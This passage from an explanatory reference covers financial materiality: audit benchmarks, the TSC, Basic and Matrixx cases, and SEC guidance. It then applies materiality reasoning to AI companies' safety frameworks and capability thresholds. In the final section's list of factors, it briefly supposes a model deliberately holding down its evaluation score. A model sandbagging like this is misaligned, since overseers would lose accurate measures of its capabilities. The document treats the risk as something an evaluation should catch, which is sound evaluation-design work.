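The manufacturer could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If its revenue is $2 billion, 1% of revenue gives a materiality level of $20 million, and the four errors no longer come close to that level. An auditor might be able to justify choosing revenue, since auditors in the survey cited volatile profits and low margins as reasons not to use profit. A manufacturer that earns 5 cents on each dollar of sales could plausibly count as low-margin.

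Auditors can also keep profit as the benchmark but adjust it. If a factory fire cuts the manufacturer's annual profit from $100 million to $20 million, using 5% of actual profit would reduce materiality to $1 million, and on the simplified formula the auditor would have to test five times as many items. The FRC's standard allows the auditor to use a "normalized" profit based on past results instead, which would keep materiality at about $5 million. This is sensible if the fire was a one-off. But $5 million is a quarter of that year's actual profit, and if the company's troubles turn out to be permanent, the auditor will have set materiality too high in the year when readers most needed a strict audit.

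### What auditors choose in practice

CEAOB also examined 495 audit files from 21 European countries, for financial years ending between December 2018 and December 2020. All the clients were "public interest entities", such as listed companies, banks and insurers. Among commercial and industrial companies, auditors based materiality on some form of pre-tax profit in about 42% of cases and on revenue in 35%. About half the bank auditors used equity. The sample was not statistical, so these percentages may not hold for European audits in general.

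Among the audits that used pre-tax profit, the average percentage differed between the four firms, which CEAOB did not name.

| Firm | Firm's guidance | Average in the survey | Materiality on a profit of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% to 8% | 5.52% | $5.52 million |
| B | Up to 5% | 4.92% | $4.92 million |
| C | 5% to 10% | 6.91% | $6.91 million |
| D | 3% to 5% | 4.81% | $4.81 million |

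If each firm applied its average to the furniture manufacturer, the $6 million of errors would exceed the materiality level at firms A, B and D but not at C. Firm C may have had different clients, which makes the comparison imperfect, and even there the total would be close enough to the level to call for more work. Still, 5% is the maximum at two of the firms and the minimum at the other two. CEAOB suggests that the firms may differ because the standards give no range, and recommends that standard-setters consider providing one.

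Eilifsen and Messier described the percentages in the US firms' guidance as highly consistent, while CEAOB found large variances among its four firms. The two studies covered different firms and years, and they may also have used different standards for consistency. A range of 3% to 10% looks narrow compared with all the percentages an auditor could choose, but it is wide enough to change the outcome for the manufacturer.

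The best evidence from the United States comes from confidential records that the eight largest firms gave the PCAOB during inspections. In *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019) used these records, from inspections between 2005 and 2015, to study 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 companies and test whether auditors applied the 5% rule by reflex, as critics had long suspected. The most common level was 5% of pre-tax profit, but levels varied a lot. Auditors seemed to weigh profit, revenue and assets together, with weights that depended on circumstances such as the company's financial performance.

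Those three measures of size explained about 90% of the variation in materiality in dollars, partly because companies differ so much in size. One company's profit can be a thousand times another's, whereas setting materiality at 10% of profit instead of 3% changes it by a factor of only about three. Size could therefore explain most of the variation in dollars even if auditors' judgments differed a good deal for similar companies.

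Choudhary and colleagues also worked out a normal range for each company and checked where in that range the auditor's figure fell. Auditors who chose a looser level, near the top of the range, worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, their clients were more likely to have to restate, or correct, accounts they had already published.

The study can't prove that looser levels caused the restatements. Auditors may choose looser levels for simple, low-risk companies, which would explain the fewer audit hours and smaller corrections. But low-risk companies should have fewer restatements, so some auditors probably set the level too high and missed errors. The PCAOB also picked many of these audits for inspection because they looked risky, which could bias the results. The researchers' tests for this bias were reassuring but could not rule it out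 completely.

### What the number leaves open

Auditors use the materiality level to decide how much to test and which errors need a closer look, but the level alone does not determine whether an error is material. Under the FRC's standard, qualitative factors can make an error below that level material, and the US securities regulator has rejected sole reliance on the 5% figure.

Suppose the manufacturer's bank can demand early repayment of a loan if profit falls below $99 million. Any one of the four $1.5 million errors would then be enough to hide a breach of the loan agreement. The FRC lists this as one such factor. Others include an error that helps managers earn a bonus and one that hides a change in the company's earnings trend. An auditor still has to judge each case, because none of these factors automatically makes an error material.

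An error above the level can also be immaterial. For example, the auditor may decide that $6 million under the wrong heading on the manufacturer's balance sheet is immaterial, as long as the amount is small compared with the items involved and the mistake doesn't affect profit or any key ratio.

Auditors set a separate, much lower materiality level in advance for some items, typically directors' pay and deals between the company and its managers' own businesses. A $200,000 error in the chief executive's reported salary might interest shareholders a great deal, although the same error would be trivial in a $200 million stock count.

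Separate levels help only with sensitive items the auditor has anticipated. Both the PCAOB and the FRC accept that auditors can't practically design tests to find every error that is material only because of its nature. An audit that works to a tolerance of $3.75 million is unlikely to find a $400 bribe to a fire inspector. Auditors can apply their judgment only to the errors they find, so the number has more influence than its official status suggests.

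### Whether to publish the number

UK auditors already publish their materiality levels. For financial periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, the FRC's revised *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 701* (2026) requires the auditor's report to give both overall and performance materiality and explain the main judgments behind them. In the United States, the PCAOB considered requiring auditors to disclose these levels but decided against it in 2017.

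The insurance example makes a good case for publishing materiality levels. Without the figure, a reader of the insurer's accounts could not tell whether the auditor had worked to €100 million or €2.25 billion, because the clean opinion would look the same. Published levels also let outsiders compare auditors without access to a regulator's files. *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (Dwyer, 2022) examined the levels in UK audit reports and found that auditors used a wide variety of benchmarks and percentages. They very often adjusted the benchmark with measures outside standard accounting rules, such as profit before certain costs. An investor who sees that an auditor has left out the same "exceptional" cost several years in a row can ask why.

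It is less clear how many investors would use the information. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) noted that researchers knew little about how readers respond to a published materiality level. They cited an earlier argument that disclosure isn't worth the added effort and risk if it doesn't affect how people analyse accounts.

One worry is that managers could use a disclosed materiality level to judge how large a misstatement the auditor would accept. If the manufacturer's actual profit was $95.2 million and its managers know that materiality is $5 million, they could overstate profit by $4.8 million to reach a forecast of $100 million. The auditing standards offer some protection, because errors are also considered together and another $200,000 of them would bring the total up to the materiality level. The PCAOB also warns that an intentional error could be material even if it is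 small.

Keeping the materiality level secret wouldn't provide much protection. A finance director can estimate it by taking 5% of profit, and European auditors already report it to the company's audit committee. US auditors don't publish the level, but companies there still leave errors in their accounts. *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, examines corrections that auditors proposed and managers declined to make. These refusals were linked to incentives to meet or beat earnings targets, and to material misstatements. Auditors seem to have noticed the danger, since they did more work and charged higher fees the following year. The study shows that managers can be tempted to leave errors uncorrected even when the level isn't published. It did not test whether publishing the level makes them more likely to do so, or to introduce errors deliberately.

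Publishing performance materiality seems riskier than publishing overall materiality. A manager who knows that performance materiality is $3.75 million can guess that the auditor may not look closely at accounts below that amount, and could hide errors in several of them. An auditor can reduce this risk by testing a few small accounts at random each year and keeping the choice secret. Investors could then still see both figures.

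During the consultation on the new UK standard, the FRC proposed that auditors should also disclose "highly material" weaknesses in a company's financial controls. According to the FRC's *Enhanced Auditor Reporting* (2026), many audit practitioners objected that the phrase was poorly defined and that firms would interpret it differently. The FRC dropped the phrase and instead asked auditors to consider whether the weakness had a "significant and pervasive" effect on how they assessed or responded to risk, and whether it was relevant to readers. The new wording gives auditors more guidance, but they still have to decide what "significant" means.

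## How securities regulators and courts judge materiality

US securities law sets no percentage below which an error is automatically immaterial. An auditor may use 5% of profit as a threshold, but if investors later sue, the court asks whether a reasonable investor would have considered the false or missing fact important. The Supreme Court settled on that test in 1976 and has since twice refused to replace it with a fixed rule for particular kinds of news. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, applies the same test to errors in accounts.

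### What a reasonable shareholder would want to know

The 1976 case was about a takeover. National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder and his family, and put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. In October 1969 the board approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National. TSC's shareholders would receive National shares and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. The two companies recommended the deal in a proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders to vote. Northway, one of TSC's shareholders, sued because the statement had left out several facts.

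One of these facts affected the price. At the market prices printed in the statement, someone with a TSC common share worth $13.25 would get National securities worth $16.19, a premium of 22%. That calculation valued each warrant at $5.25. The investment bank that had judged the deal fair valued the warrants at about $3.50, because National was about to issue many more of them. At that value, the premium fell to 2%. The companies replied that TSC's share price had already risen on news of the deal. At the prices of early October, when they set the terms, the premium was 14% even at the lower warrant value.

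In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's definition of a material fact as any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The appeals court had ruled for Northway without a trial on some of the omissions, including the warrant valuation. The Supreme Court objected that the definition covered facts with any chance of mattering to a shareholder, however unlikely. It warned that a company facing heavy damages for leaving out such facts might protect itself by publishing everything and "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

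The Court replaced "might" with "would", so a fact is material only if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder who had to vote would think it important. A shareholder who sues doesn't have to show that anyone would have voted differently, which courts can rarely establish after the event. Someone who learns that the premium is 14% rather than 22% may well still vote for the deal, but would probably want to think about it first.

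The Court also described the test as whether the missing fact was likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to a reasonable investor. Northway complained, for example, that the statement didn't mention that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board. But it did disclose National's 34% stake, its five nominees and their jobs at National, so the justices doubted that the chairmanship added much. If the companies had hidden the stake and the nominees, the Court said, the statement would have been indisputably misleading. A fact can therefore be material in one document but not in another that discloses more.

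Neither Northway nor the companies had won. The justices left it to a trial to decide whether the omission about the premium was material, because a judge can find an omission material without a trial only if it is so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree.

### Mergers that might never happen

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with merger talks, which are much less certain than a takeover proposal put to a vote. In September 1976, Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, began talking to Combustion Engineering about a possible merger. Over the next two years it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Investors who had sold after the first denial sued, arguing that the false statements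 had kept the price down.

Basic asked the Court to hold that merger talks become material only when both sides agree in principle on the price and structure of the deal. Under that rule, a company could deny earlier talks without committing securities fraud. Several appeals courts had accepted some version of the rule, and its supporters gave three reasons for it.

The first was that early talks often collapse, so news of them could give investors false hope. The Court replied that investors can understand that a merger is uncertain if someone tells them so, and quoted an appeals judge's complaint that the argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". Supporters also argued that companies need secrecy to negotiate. The Court thought this might be a reason to let a company keep quiet, which Basic had not done, but that it had no bearing on whether investors would care about the talks.

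The remaining argument was that managers could easily follow a bright-line rule. The Court agreed, but said that ease of use did not justify leaving out information that investors would consider significant. Any rule that makes one event decisive will include some unimportant cases or exclude some important ones. The Court also rejected the appeals court's view in Basic's case that a company's denial of the talks was enough to make them material, because a statement can be false and still concern something trivial.

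For uncertain events, the Court adopted a test that an appeals court had used in 1968, which balances the probability of the event against its magnitude. Suppose a small company's shares are worth $30 if it stays independent and $46 if a buyer takes it over. A 10% chance of a takeover adds $1.60 to the expected value of each share, or about 5%. A 90% chance of winning a contract worth 50 cents a share adds only 45 cents. An investor would have more reason to ask about the takeover, even though it is much less likely.

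To judge probability, the justices suggested looking at how seriously the companies were taking the talks, such as whether the board had passed resolutions or instructed investment bankers. For magnitude, they pointed to the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. They didn't tell judges to multiply the two, and nobody in the middle of merger talks knows the odds very precisely. All six justices who took part agreed on this part of the decision, and they sent the case back to the lower courts to apply the new test.

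### Side effects without statistical proof

Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a range of cold remedies. Investors sued the company, alleging that one remedy, a zinc product used in the nose, made up about 70% of its sales, and that Matrixx had known for years of reports that users were losing their sense of smell. A doctor called the company in 1999 about a cluster of his patients. A researcher in Colorado told it about earlier studies linking zinc to loss of smell, and by September 2003 a colleague of hers had seen ten patients with the problem.

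The next month Matrixx said it expected revenue to rise by more than 50%, and in January 2004 it raised the forecast to 80%. When a news agency reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was looking into complaints, the share price fell from $13.55 to $11.97. Matrixx called the allegations "completely unfounded", and the price recovered to $13.40. Three days later a national television programme covered the Colorado findings, and the price fell to $9.94.

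Matrixx argued that reports of side effects are immaterial unless there are enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce them. Otherwise, the company reasoned, a report shows only that someone took a drug and then had a problem. A trial judge agreed and dismissed the case. According to the National Law Review, appeals courts in three other parts of the country had also held that drug companies did not have to disclose such reports without statistically significant evidence.

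In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to adopt a rule that reports of a drug's side effects cannot be material unless they show a statistically significant risk. Doctors and regulators often infer that a drug causes harm from other evidence, such as how soon the symptoms appear, whether a biological mechanism is plausible, and whether similar products have the same effect. If they act on such evidence, reasonable investors may do so too. Statistically significant results may also be impossible to get, because the side effect is too rare or the experiment would be unethical.

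A clinical trial can easily miss a rare effect. If a product destroys the sense of smell of one user in 10,000, a trial in which 1,000 people use it has about a 90% chance of finding no cases. Matrixx had told the public that no clinical trial of its kind of product had produced a report of lost smell. That could have been true even if the product was dangerous. Similarly, a small uplift trial of an AI model can find no clear evidence of a danger without ruling it out.

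Under the Court's ruling, judges have to consider the source, content and context of side-effect reports, because not every report is material. The FDA entered nearly 500,000 such reports in 2009 alone, and most would mean little to an investor. In this case, the reports came from medical professionals, earlier research supported them, and they threatened the company's main product. Statistical significance still counts as evidence, but reports can be material without it.

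The justices had to assume the investors' allegations were true because the case had not gone to trial, and they decided only that it could continue. They also stressed that a company has no general duty to disclose every material fact. It must disclose what is needed to keep its other statements from being misleading, so Matrixx could have reduced its obligations by saying less about its growth and the safety of its product.

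### The SEC's response to the 5% habit

Company accounts seem better suited to a fixed rule than merger talks or side effects, because an accountant can usually express an error as a percentage. By the late 1990s, many companies and auditors assumed that an error below 5% was immaterial unless something outrageous had happened, such as a senior manager stealing from the company. In a 1998 speech, Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complained that some companies were exploiting this assumption by deliberately recording errors within a percentage ceiling and then defending them as too small to matter.

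The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) is not a formal rule, but it gives the views of the SEC staff, who review companies' accounts. It considers a company whose combined errors overstated its profit by 4%. The managers and the auditor had concluded that the errors were immaterial because no single item was wrong by more than 5%. The staff replied that exclusive reliance on any such percentage had "no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

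The staff did not object to using 5% as a first step. A company and its auditor can make a preliminary assumption that an error below 5% is unlikely to be material, but they then have to look at the circumstances. The staff listed nine circumstances that could make a small error material. The examples below are invented, and most use the furniture manufacturer with a profit of about $100 million.

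| Circumstance | Example |
|---|---|
| How precisely the company can measure the item | The manufacturer gets its bank balance wrong by $1 million, which is harder to excuse than being $1 million out on future warranty claims |
| The error hides a change in earnings or another trend | Profit falls from $100 million to $99.5 million, but the accounts show a rise to $100.5 million |
| It hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts | Analysts expect $2.00 a share, and the company earns $1.99 but reports $2.00 |
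| It turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | A struggling company loses $200,000 but reports a profit of $100,000 |
| It affects an important part of the business | Managers call a small online shop the future of the company and overstate its sales by $1 million |
| It affects compliance with regulations | A bank is slightly short of the capital its regulator requires, but its accounts show enough |
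| It affects compliance with a loan or other contract | The lender can demand repayment if profit falls below $99 million, and a profit of $98.5 million becomes $99.5 million |
| It increases managers' pay | Bonuses start at a profit of $100 million, and $99.8 million becomes $100.1 million |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | The accounts record a $400 bribe to a fire inspector as a repair |

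In several of these examples, the error moves a figure across a threshold set by someone else, such as a forecast, a capital requirement or a bonus target. The manufacturer's $300,000 error is only 0.3% of its profit, but it determines whether the managers get their bonuses. The same error would not change anyone's pay at a manufacturer that was $10 million short of the target.

The list is not exhaustive. If managers expect the market to react strongly to news of an error, perhaps because similar news has moved the share price before, the SEC staff wanted them to take that into account. But the staff considered share prices too blunt a measure to use alone. An error may still be material for one of the other reasons even if managers expect no reaction.

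### Errors that managers make on purpose

The SEC staff's view is that managers' intent does not automatically make a misstatement material, but can be strong evidence that it is. A finance director who deliberately adds $2 million to profit presumably thinks that investors will care about the difference, so he will find it awkward to argue later that no reasonable investor would. The staff also thought that investors would want to know if managers made a practice of misstating earnings up to just below a percentage threshold, because the practice lets managers secretly adjust any figure they publish by almost that percentage.

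A deliberate error can be illegal even if it is immaterial. US law separately requires listed companies to keep accurate books "in reasonable detail", meaning enough detail to satisfy careful officials running their own affairs. SEC staff suggested asking how significant the error was, how it arose, how much it would cost to correct, and how clear the accounting rules were. A small mistake that slips through an ordinary billing system probably isn't a violation, but an error of the same size could be if senior managers left it in the accounts to improve the results.

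This separate duty covers much of what a materiality test would miss. An auditor who discovers that a client has broken the law must normally tell the company's managers and make sure that its audit committee knows, whether or not the amount is material. The auditor can't avoid this duty by offsetting one illegal entry against another. Clearly inconsequential acts are exempt.

### Whether circumstances can excuse a large error

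The SEC staff presented their nine circumstances as reasons why a small error might be material, but did not offer a matching list of reasons to overlook a large one. This has allowed companies to argue that circumstances should also be able to make a large error immaterial.

That argument has some logic. The bulletin quotes a principle from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, that size alone is not generally enough to judge materiality. If a small error can be material because of its circumstances, a large one could be immaterial for the same reason. Percentages can also mislead when profit is close to zero. At a company with $2 billion of sales and $1 million of profit, a $60,000 error would exceed the 5% level, but few investors would probably care about that amount in a business of that size.

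The first item on the list can itself be used to excuse an error. The FASB accepted that larger deviations may be immaterial when an item is harder to estimate. A company can know almost exactly what it owes its suppliers but be unable to predict the cost of a lawsuit to within several million dollars, so an error that would be alarming in the supplier figure could be trivial in the lawsuit estimate.

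The other circumstances are much less useful for excusing a large error. Investors use the profit figure to value the company, so a 20% error in it is not immaterial just because it didn't affect bonuses, breach a loan agreement or hide a bribe. Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, took roughly this position in March 2022. He accepted that a large error could be immaterial, but warned that this becomes harder to justify as the error grows, and that the relevant circumstances might not be those on the 1999 list.

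Munter's position seems right, partly because a company that wants to avoid correcting its accounts can usually find a few reassuring circumstances. If any of these could outweigh an error of any percentage, the percentage would constrain only companies that were already willing to correct their accounts.

### Where regulators use fixed numbers

US regulators do use numbers for some narrower questions. The SEC bulletin notes that the FASB had found official guides of 1% to 10% for particular disclosures. The FASB declined to set a general percentage because it thought only people who had all the facts could judge materiality. In 1977 an advisory committee similarly told the SEC that hoping for a formula was unrealistic.

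SEC rules have long let companies omit many ordinary damages claims from their list of legal proceedings if the amount involved is no more than 10% of current assets (mainly cash and assets the company expects to turn into cash within a year). In 2006 the SEC chose $120,000 as the amount above which a listed company generally had to disclose deals with its directors, senior managers and their close relatives. Disclosure was required only if the person had a "material" interest in the deal, so the company still had to judge which deals above the threshold to report.

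Fixed numbers suit these questions because each number covers one kind of item, which companies can count in much the same way. Including a few unimportant items also does little harm. If a company reports a harmless $130,000 contract with a director's sister, readers lose a few seconds. A general materiality threshold would have to cover everything from bribes to mergers, and a company that misstated or omitted something above it might have to correct its accounts or pay damages.

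Regulators can also ask for information before anyone knows whether it is important. When Matrixx was receiving complaints about Zicam, makers of over-the-counter medicines didn't have to report such complaints to the FDA. In 2006 Congress required these companies to report every serious side effect within 15 business days. The FDA can look for a pattern across thousands of reports that an investor would have little idea how to use. A simple rule for reporting to a specialist regulator can therefore work alongside a more demanding test for what companies must tell the public.

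### Is the test too unpredictable?

Companies can reasonably complain that they can't know in advance what a court will consider material. In all three Supreme Court cases, experienced judges read the same facts and disagreed. The appeals court in the TSC case thought some omissions were so clearly material that no trial was necessary, but the Supreme Court disagreed. In Basic's case, the trial judge threw out the claim, the appeals court revived it under a different test, and the Supreme Court rejected both approaches.

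These cases make the problem look worse than it is, though, because the Supreme Court usually takes cases on which lower courts have disagreed. Most errors are so small or so large that no lawyer would bother to argue about them. Accountants can also use 5% as a starting point and then check the listed circumstances.

A more predictable rule would also be easier to evade. Under Basic's proposed rule, two companies could have settled almost everything about a merger, put off agreeing on the final price, and denied in the meantime that they were negotiating. Under Matrixx's, a company with a worrying product might have had less reason to pay for a large study, since a statistically significant result could have made the product's risks material. The U.S. Supreme Court was probably right to accept some uncertainty for honest managers in order to make evasion harder.

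### Who bears the cost

A test that depends on the facts is expensive to apply. If reasonable people could disagree about materiality, the question generally has to go to trial, and a company may settle a weak claim rather than pay for years of litigation. Companies may also publish more than they need to, as Supreme Court justices worried in 1976.

HBW Insight (2011), a trade publication for makers of consumer health products, reported that the Matrixx decision lowered the threshold for disclosure by companies. It did so in the parts of the country where courts had required statistical significance. But the justices also wrote that the mere existence of complaints was not enough, so a company with only a few scattered reports still has a good defence.

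Investors who sue for fraud must prove materiality and also show that the company intended to deceive them or, as many courts accept, was extremely reckless. A manager who made an honest mistake about what investors would care about therefore has some protection, even if a court later disagrees. For bookkeeping, the SEC staff did not expect a company to spend a lot of money correcting a small error, and quoted a former chairman's advice against spending thousands of dollars to conserve hundreds.

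A more lenient law would shift the costs to investors. Those who sold their shares after Basic's first denial lost the chance to sell at $46. If merger talks had counted as material only after an agreement in principle, the company would have saved its legal fees and those investors would have borne the loss.

### Judging with hindsight

Courts and regulators usually judge materiality after they know how things turned out. By the time the Basic case reached a court, everyone knew that the merger had gone ahead. That knowledge makes it hard to see the talks as Basic's managers saw them in 1977, when the talks could easily have failed. In hindsight, the early meetings look like steps towards a deal, and a merger that had a 10% chance of happening can seem to have had a 50% chance.

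The legal test is supposed to prevent this, because it asks how probable and how large the event was at the time of the statement. The evidence that the U.S. Supreme Court recommended, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers, also dates from before the outcome, so a company with good records can use them to show how uncertain the outcome was. But a company with poor records has little evidence to offer, and a judge can't make jurors forget that the merger happened.

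The Matrixx decision contains a mild example of the difficulty. To show that regulators act without statistically significant evidence, the justices cited a 2009 FDA warning letter to the company that mentioned 130 reports of lost smell. The investors sued over statements Matrixx had made by early February 2004, when far fewer reports were known. The letter was fair evidence of how the FDA makes decisions, and the justices relied on earlier reports to judge what Matrixx should have disclosed. Still, a reader who has just learned about 130 cases will probably take the first ten more seriously than they would have otherwise.

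In the 1999 bulletin, SEC staff tried to address part of the problem by encouraging companies and auditors to discuss unusual accounting questions with them promptly, and warned that a disagreement after publication could have severe consequences. A company can do this when it knows that a transaction is unusual, but not when an error has gone unnoticed. By the time someone finds the error, investors may have been relying on the wrong figures for years.

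## Applying materiality reasoning to AI thresholds

Anthropic and Google both use the word "material" in their safety frameworks. In a few places, a framework also names the outsider whose view counts, as securities law names the reasonable investor. Elsewhere, readers have to guess how big something must be and to whom it must matter.

### What "material" means in the frameworks

Anthropic's rule for "significantly redacted" risk reports comes closest to the legal test because it depends on what a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important. But a report counts as significantly redacted only if the cuts also leave readers of the public version unable to judge its conclusions, a condition that securities law doesn't have. Anthropic could therefore remove something important without the report counting as significantly redacted, as long as readers could still judge the conclusions.

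The company applies this test to itself. A report counts if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it does. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and can object.

Anthropic also asks outside reviewers about the "materiality" of its redactions, in a narrower sense: a redaction is material if it bears on one of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report. METR (2026) used this criterion, along with three others, to judge five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Under this definition, if a reviewer reads the secret evidence and agrees with the company, no redaction is material, even if the public can't check the argument at all. The other three criteria partly make up for this by covering the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, and the balance between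 Anthropic's interests and the public's.

METR's own use of "materially" is more practical. When it reviewed another Anthropic report, METR (2026) promised a further review if later changes to the public version "materially affect our opinions". METR can apply that test because it knows what its opinions are and what would change them.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold it had set for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The private version also said, however, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A safety researcher would want to know that Anthropic was unsure whether it had crossed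 the threshold.

Some of Anthropic's duties depend on the threshold itself, so it would seem weak for Anthropic to reply that its test concerns the overall level of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did agree that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, whether or not they had crossed the threshold.

One of those duties is external review. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, Anthropic has to arrange one only when a significantly redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls this level of capability "a very high bar". The private evidence in August was about whether Anthropic had reached it, so if the Trust made no request, Anthropic could avoid a review by concluding, on evidence outsiders can't see,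 that its models fall short. Anthropic let METR review the report anyway, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Google uses the phrase "material capability increases" for changes in an updated model that call for a new full assessment. To look for them, it considers factors such as the new version's size and general benchmark scores, and it may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. The glossary defines these increases as "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in model performance" that could "materially undermine" Google's reasons for accepting the risk. This definition is circular because it uses "material" and "materially" to explain what counts as material.

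Even with every "material" deleted, the definition still covers any increase that could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. Google gives the example of a new version that reaches a critical level the old one hadn't reached. Much like the test for investors, this test is about the effect on a decision, but it doesn't specify how large a smaller increase must be to count, and it relies on Google's own beliefs. Suppose an update raises a model's score on a virology test from 40% to 47%, and a score of 60% would put it at the critical level. One employee could call the increase immaterial because the model is still well below 60%. Another could reply that the update removed about a third of the 20-point margin that Google relied on when it accepted the risk.

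Google also uses "material" in its lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it creates a "material risk" of attacks with significant but not severe harm. There the word seems to describe how likely an attack is, whereas in the glossary it describes how much a model has changed. Accountants also apply "material" to many things, but they can always ask whether a reader of the accounts would care.

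### Assurance without materiality

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors check AI companies' safety claims, much as accountants check companies' finances. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor tests one system for a few weeks and mostly trusts what the company says. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, auditors monitor the company continuously and could catch deliberate deception.

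Their glossary defines "reasonable assurance", the accounting term for a fairly high degree of confidence, and matches it to the second level, but it has no entry for materiality. A financial auditor gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, where "reasonable" describes how sure the auditor is and "material" describes how large an error the auditor is looking for. An AI auditor who used only reasonable assurance could be very confident in a company's safety claims without having decided how large a flaw would make those claims wrong.

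Brundage and colleagues still use the word "material". Their third level requires auditors to verify "all material aspects" of a company's safety cases, and they say an audit's conclusions should lapse after a material change. They acknowledge that, unlike in finance, nobody has agreed how large a change in capability should trigger a new audit, and they call for work on the question. Similarly, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that "fails to identify material capability" in its sample list of risks but doesn't explain which capabilities are material.

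Brundage and colleagues discuss figures only for the auditor's own income. A client's fees are material if they could reasonably be seen as a threat to the auditor's independence, and other fields often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of the auditing firm's annual fees. A number is easier to choose here because fees are measured in dollars and the concern is widely understood. Still, Brundage and colleagues suspect AI auditors might need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier companies to audit.

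### A two-step test

AI companies could fill the gap by adapting the SEC staff's approach to accounting errors. An accountant may start by presuming that an error below 5% is immaterial, but must then check whether the circumstances make it material. An AI company could set a cut-off score before testing and presume that any model scoring below it has not crossed the capability threshold. It would then check the result against a written list of factors. If any factor applied, the company could no longer rely on the presumption, and would have to produce better evidence that the model was below the threshold or treat the threshold as crossed.

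The list below is this reference's own illustration, and no company or regulator has adopted it.

| Accounting factor | AI counterpart | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| How precisely the company can measure the item | Weak elicitation | Testers used fewer tools or attempts than a determined attacker would |
| The error hides a change in trend | A sharp change in trend | The score rose much faster than it did between earlier models |
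| The error moves profit across a bonus or loan target | A result that changes the release decision | A debatable scoring choice puts the model below the cut-off and allows its release |
| Small errors add up | Several near-misses together | The model falls just short on several related tests |
| Managers made the error on purpose | A deliberately low score | The model, or someone at the company, may have held the score down |
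| None | Irreversible harm | The company could not undo the release if it turned out to be wrong |

The first factor should work in the opposite direction for AI. Accountants tolerate a larger error in an item that is hard to estimate, such as the cost of a lawsuit. Poor measurement of a dangerous capability should count against an AI company, because otherwise the company could excuse a worrying result by testing badly.

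These factors can only make the finding more cautious, so they cannot excuse a score above the cut-off. If the score is high because the test is faulty, the company can fix the test and run it again.

Suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights. The company's cut-off is 50% on a test of 1,000 questions about failed laboratory procedures, and the model gets 450 right, or 45%. That score is 10% below the cut-off, so the company initially presumes that the model has not crossed the threshold.

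The details are less reassuring. The company's last three models scored 20%, 24% and 28%, so scores had been rising by 4 points per model before the new one gained 17. Testers gave the new model one attempt at each question and no search tool. A search tool had added 6 points to the previous model's score, and the same gain would bring the new model to 51%. The new model also refused 60 questions, which the testers marked as wrong. Marking them as correct, as OpenAI did in one set of scores for GPT-6 Astra, would also have raised its score to 51%.

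The company could rerun the test with a search tool, several attempts per question, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A score of 46% would remove most of the worry, but at 53% the company would have to treat the threshold as crossed. It should also do so if it doesn't rerun the test, particularly since it can't take back the weights once they are published.

Suppose another company's model also scores 45%, but testers gave it every tool and many attempts, and it refused no requests. The company's previous two models scored 42% and 44%. The new model is far below the cut-off on every other test and runs only on the company's own servers. None of the factors applies, so the presumption holds, even though this model has the same score as the first company's model.

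Near-misses are harder to combine than accounting errors. An auditor can add up four errors of $1.5 million each, but adding a score of 45% on one test to 46% on another makes no sense. The combined risk depends partly on whether an attacker needs all of the tested abilities or only one. Suppose a model falls just short on three tests, each for a different step of an attack, and on each test there is a 25% chance that its true ability is above the cut-off. If these chances are independent and help with any one step is enough for the attacker, the chance that the model can give enough help is about 58%. If the attacker needs help with all three steps, the chance is about 1.6%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because testers who used poor methods on one test probably used them on all three. If the model's true abilities were either all above the cut-offs or all below them, both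 figures would be 25%.

### A real near-miss

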